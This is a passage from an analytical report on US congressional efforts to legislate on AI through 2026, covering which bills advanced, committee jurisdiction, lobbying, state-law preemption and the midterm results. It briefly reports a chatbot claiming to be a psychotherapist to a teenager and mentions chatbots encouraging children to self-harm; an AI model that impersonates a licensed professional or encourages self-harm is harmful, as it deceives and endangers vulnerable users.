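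The bill's rule against chatbots posing as licensed therapists shows how hard it is to separate these influences. It could have come from the psychologists' association, which had already asked regulators to act on this, or from Megan Garcia, who told senators that a chatbot had claimed to be a psychotherapist when talking to her son.

The main objection to the bill is that checking children's ages means checking adults' ages too. Senator Alex Padilla voted for it but worried about the security of the data companies would collect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still found important definitions unclear in the revised bill. A lonely user can treat a general-purpose chatbot as a friend, so a company might not know whether its product counted as a companion. No floor vote was scheduled when the committee approved the bill.

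### Did modest requests do better?

The table shows how far the main bills got.

| Request | Academics who supported it | Main bill | Furthest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing | Li, Etchemendy | CREATE AI Act | Committee approval in both chambers |
| Money and standards for testing | Murdick | Future of AI Innovation Act | Senate committee approval |
| Access to platform data | Persily, Russell | Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | Introduced |
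| Labels | Russell, Bengio | AI Transparency in Elections Act | Senate committee approval |
| Limits on children's chatbots | Prinstein | GUARD Act | Senate committee approval |
| Removal of fake intimate images | Franks, Citron | Take It Down Act | Law |

Five of these six bills won committee approval and one became law. None of the seven comparison bills, which cover testing, shutdown, superintelligence and liability, has a recorded committee approval. They are the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the FRONTIER Act, Warner's testing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, the Sanders-Casar ban, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act and the AI LEAD Act.

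The one law is very weak evidence of which kind of request does better. If one of the 13 bills had passed by chance, it would have had a 6 in 13 chance (46 per cent) of coming from the first group. The difference in committee approvals is harder to attribute to chance. If five approvals had been distributed at random among the 13 bills, all five would have gone to the first group only about once in 215 times.

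That calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because these are well-known bills rather than a random sample. Also, four of the seven bills in the second group were introduced only in July or September 2026, so committees had little time to consider them.

The burden on companies doesn't fully explain the outcomes either. The GUARD Act would ban a product and create criminal penalties, yet no senator on the committee voted against it. The platform data bill would have required much less of companies, but it never reached a vote. The GUARD and Take It Down Acts both responded to young victims whose families could describe what had happened to them, while a professor warning about a future loss of control has no such witnesses.

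### Why most AI bills stall

AI affects so many subjects that no committee is in charge of it. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico listed national security, biotechnology, energy, communications, financial markets and employment among the areas it affects (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The bill to ban superintelligence went to the House Oversight Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*), so its supporters have to persuade two groups of members with different interests and expertise.

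The effort to protect children from chatbots shows how this can slow even a popular idea, because each new bill gave lawmakers more details to negotiate. The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act, but Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, had just introduced his own bill, based on accounts that parents manage. John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced another in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), and Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed a further bill in July, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). In August a Senate committee approved four child-safety measures that conflicted with a package the House had already passed. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety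 Legislation Clears Panel*.

A bill that gets out of committee still needs time on the Senate floor. Unless every senator agrees to pass it quickly, the majority leader usually has to hold a vote to end debate, which requires 60 senators' support and can take several days. Leaders save those days for budgets, nominations and their own priorities, so the crowded timetable delays AI bills partly because leaders have ranked other matters above them. In November 2026 the Senate found time for a bill on permits for energy projects, voting 73 to 25 to advance it. The bill would also protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

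Companies also spend heavily to influence legislation. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times its 2023 total. In the 2026 elections, industry political groups spent tens of millions of dollars, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. But the groups mostly backed candidates in one-sided races and sometimes cancelled each other out, partly because Anthropic often wants stricter rules than its rivals. The industry's opponents apparently have less money. In December a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt advanced AI development.

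These totals don't show what the spending achieved. Hawley said the industry lobbied hard against the GUARD Act at the last minute, but the committee still passed it unanimously. Companies may have been more successful at weakening the text than at winning votes, though privacy groups also wanted narrower age checks. Lobbying may matter most for bills that never get a vote, because a chair can drop a bill without explaining why.

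Trump's opposition also makes lawmakers less willing to spend time on strict rules. One of his executive orders ruled out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard. However, he signed the Take It Down Act and has said he favours kill switches. A sponsor can reasonably expect him to sign a narrow bill about children or fraud, but not one that sets up a licensing agency.

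### The fight over state laws

Members of Congress also disagree about whether a federal AI law should override state laws. Companies want one set of rules, while many state officials want to keep protections they have already passed. In May 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute asked a House subcommittee for a moratorium on excessive AI regulation. In his account of the hearing, he said that more than 1,000 AI bills had appeared in the first four months of that year. The burden on companies is smaller than that number suggests, because most bills never become law.

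The House had by then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into its budget bill. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but its contents must mainly concern the budget, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with him, with exceptions for children and artists, but abandoned the deal because she thought the exceptions were too weak. Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, a problem she had raised with Russell a year earlier.

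On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, but opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests. The moratorium was certain to lose once the deal had collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

Supporters of preemption tried again in December 2025 to get it into the annual defence bill, but failed. Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft a federal law to replace them. The order could not cancel state laws by itself, so states could keep enforcing them unless a court blocked them.

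Obernolte and Trahan attempted a compromise in their June 2026 draft. States would not be able to regulate how companies develop the most advanced models, but they could regulate models already in use and apply general laws to AI. A state could probably still punish a company whose chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm. It is less clear whether the state could require the company to train the chatbot to refuse such conversations, because that rule would cover both development and use.

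By December 2026 lawmakers still had not agreed on preemption of state laws, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Many companies want preemption more than anything else from Congress, so supporters of regulation have little reason to grant it without a strong federal standard in return. If the talks fail, those supporters still have the state laws. But companies may prefer a mixture of state laws to a strict national law, so both sides can find it easier to wait.

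### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026 and will choose the committee chairs from January. They will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes, and they can invite scientists who until now have spoken mostly at informal events. John Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader that the party could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

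Even with 56 seats and every Democrat in agreement, Democrats would need four Republican votes to end debate on most bills and 11 to override a veto. Some Republican support is plausible. Cruz, who objected to many earlier proposals, said he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk, and he and Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would require developers to test models with government experts. Finding enough Republicans to override Trump would be much harder.

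Voters' concern about AI may help. In an exit poll, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Local voters also backed restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 ballot measures, according to Hickok and Rotenberg. But the poll asked about AI and data centres together, and someone angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on testing AI models, so the results show Congress more clearly what voters think about data centres than about AI itself.

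Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the legislative framework the White House published in March 2026. In it, the White House asked Congress to protect children, limit electricity costs and respect intellectual property, among other things. Seeking common ground there would favour a bill like the GUARD Act, and it might also let Congress claim success on AI without dealing with the dangers Bengio and Russell described.

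### A select committee on AI

Hickenlooper also proposed a select committee on AI to help the Senate keep up with the technology. Luján and Ruben Gallego of Arizona had made similar requests in September, and House Democrats were considering their own committee. Chris Van Hollen, a candidate for majority leader, went further and called for a joint committee of both chambers, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* presented the idea as a way to deal with the dangers of AI that automates AI research.

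A joint committee could hear each scientist once instead of having a dozen committees each start from the beginning. Its staff could also rebuild the technical knowledge Congress lost when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

The chairs of existing committees have reason to resist a select committee. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who is due to lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Sanders did not immediately endorse the plan. Luján tried to reassure them by writing that a select committee would "complement, not displace" their work. But if it can only hold hearings and make recommendations, it may produce another report like those of the Senate working group and the House task force.

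Congress has given a special committee more power before. In 2002 the House set up a select committee on homeland security that collected recommendations from the standing committees and combined them into one bill, which became law five months after the committee was created. But this was the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the president wanted the law. An AI committee with the same powers could solve the jurisdiction problem, but the president could still veto its bill.

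In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) proposed a different solution, a commission of public officials and private experts from both parties. She cited the September 11 commission as a precedent, and wanted Congress to take some steps immediately rather than wait for the AI commission to finish. Outside members might find it easier to compromise because they would not face re-election. But the September 11 commission took about 20 months to report. An AI commission that started in January 2027 and took as long would report in September 2028, two months before a presidential election.
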